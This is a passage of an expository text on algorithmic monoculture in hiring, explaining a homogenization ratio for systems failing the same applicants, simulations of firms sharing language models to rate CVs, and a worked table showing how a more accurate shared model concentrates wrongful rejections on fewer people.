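
Kleinberg and Raghavan measure losses to employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the people whom every system fails, such as an applicant who gets no interviews anywhere. They compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed people independently:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}$$

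Here $f_i$ is the failure rate of system $i$. When $H$ is 1, joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. For the three models at the start of this section, the expected rate of joint failure is 0.8%. A common cause on half the questions raises the observed rate to 10.4%, so $H$ is 13. If the models are identical, $H$ is 25.

Bommasani and colleagues use a ratio so that accurate systems aren't overlooked just because they fail few people. But the highest possible ratio depends on the failure rate. Three identical systems have an $H$ of 400 if each fails 5% of people, but an $H$ of only 25 if each fails 20%, even though four times as many people are failed in the second case. The ratio is therefore easier to interpret alongside the number of people affected.

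In experiments on three datasets, systems consistently failed together more often when they shared training data. Sharing a pre-trained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Failures overlapped more when developers trained only a new final layer than when they fine-tuned the model.

The risk in hiring depends partly on how many employers buy from the same supplier. The vendor HireVue reported in 2021 that it had 700 client companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. Human recruiters can share biases too, but the amount of bias varies between firms. Bommasani's team cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant treated unfairly by one firm might therefore have a better chance at another.

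Kim's team used their CV ratings to test how often every firm would reject the same applicant. In a simulated market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models chosen at random, about 20% got none. Exclusion was much higher when all the firms used one model, but only slightly higher when they all used models from one company or the latest model from each company. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case independent, fair evaluators would also have rejected them.

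### When the shared model is the better one

One argument for sharing a model is that it may be the most accurate one available. A majority vote of three independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time is wrong 10.4% of the time, so a single model with an 8% error rate would do better. In the example with two firms, sharing the algorithm lowers their gains only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both choose it, and above it, they gain more by sharing it than by keeping their evaluators.

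*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much monoculture can reduce total welfare in a model of a hiring market, and concludes that it seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. Whether the same is true in other models is an open question.

Kim's team also simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. Among firms using language models, those that all used the same randomly chosen model did worst at hiring the best applicants. Firms did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this disadvantage.

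Applicants who got a job were better off when all the firms used the same model, because those it ranked highly received several offers and could choose the firm they liked best. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to get a job when all the firms used one model, compared with seven times when firms ranked applicants at random. That helps people who can't apply widely, but someone the model ranks low gains little from applying elsewhere.

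A more accurate shared model can therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while concentrating them on fewer people. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers:

| | Three independent systems, each with a 20% error rate | One shared system with a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 600 | 150 |
| People wrongly rejected by all three employers | 8 | 50 |

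Each employer's error rate falls by three-quarters, but more than six times as many qualified people are rejected by every employer. An employer that checks only its own decisions would notice only the lower error rate.
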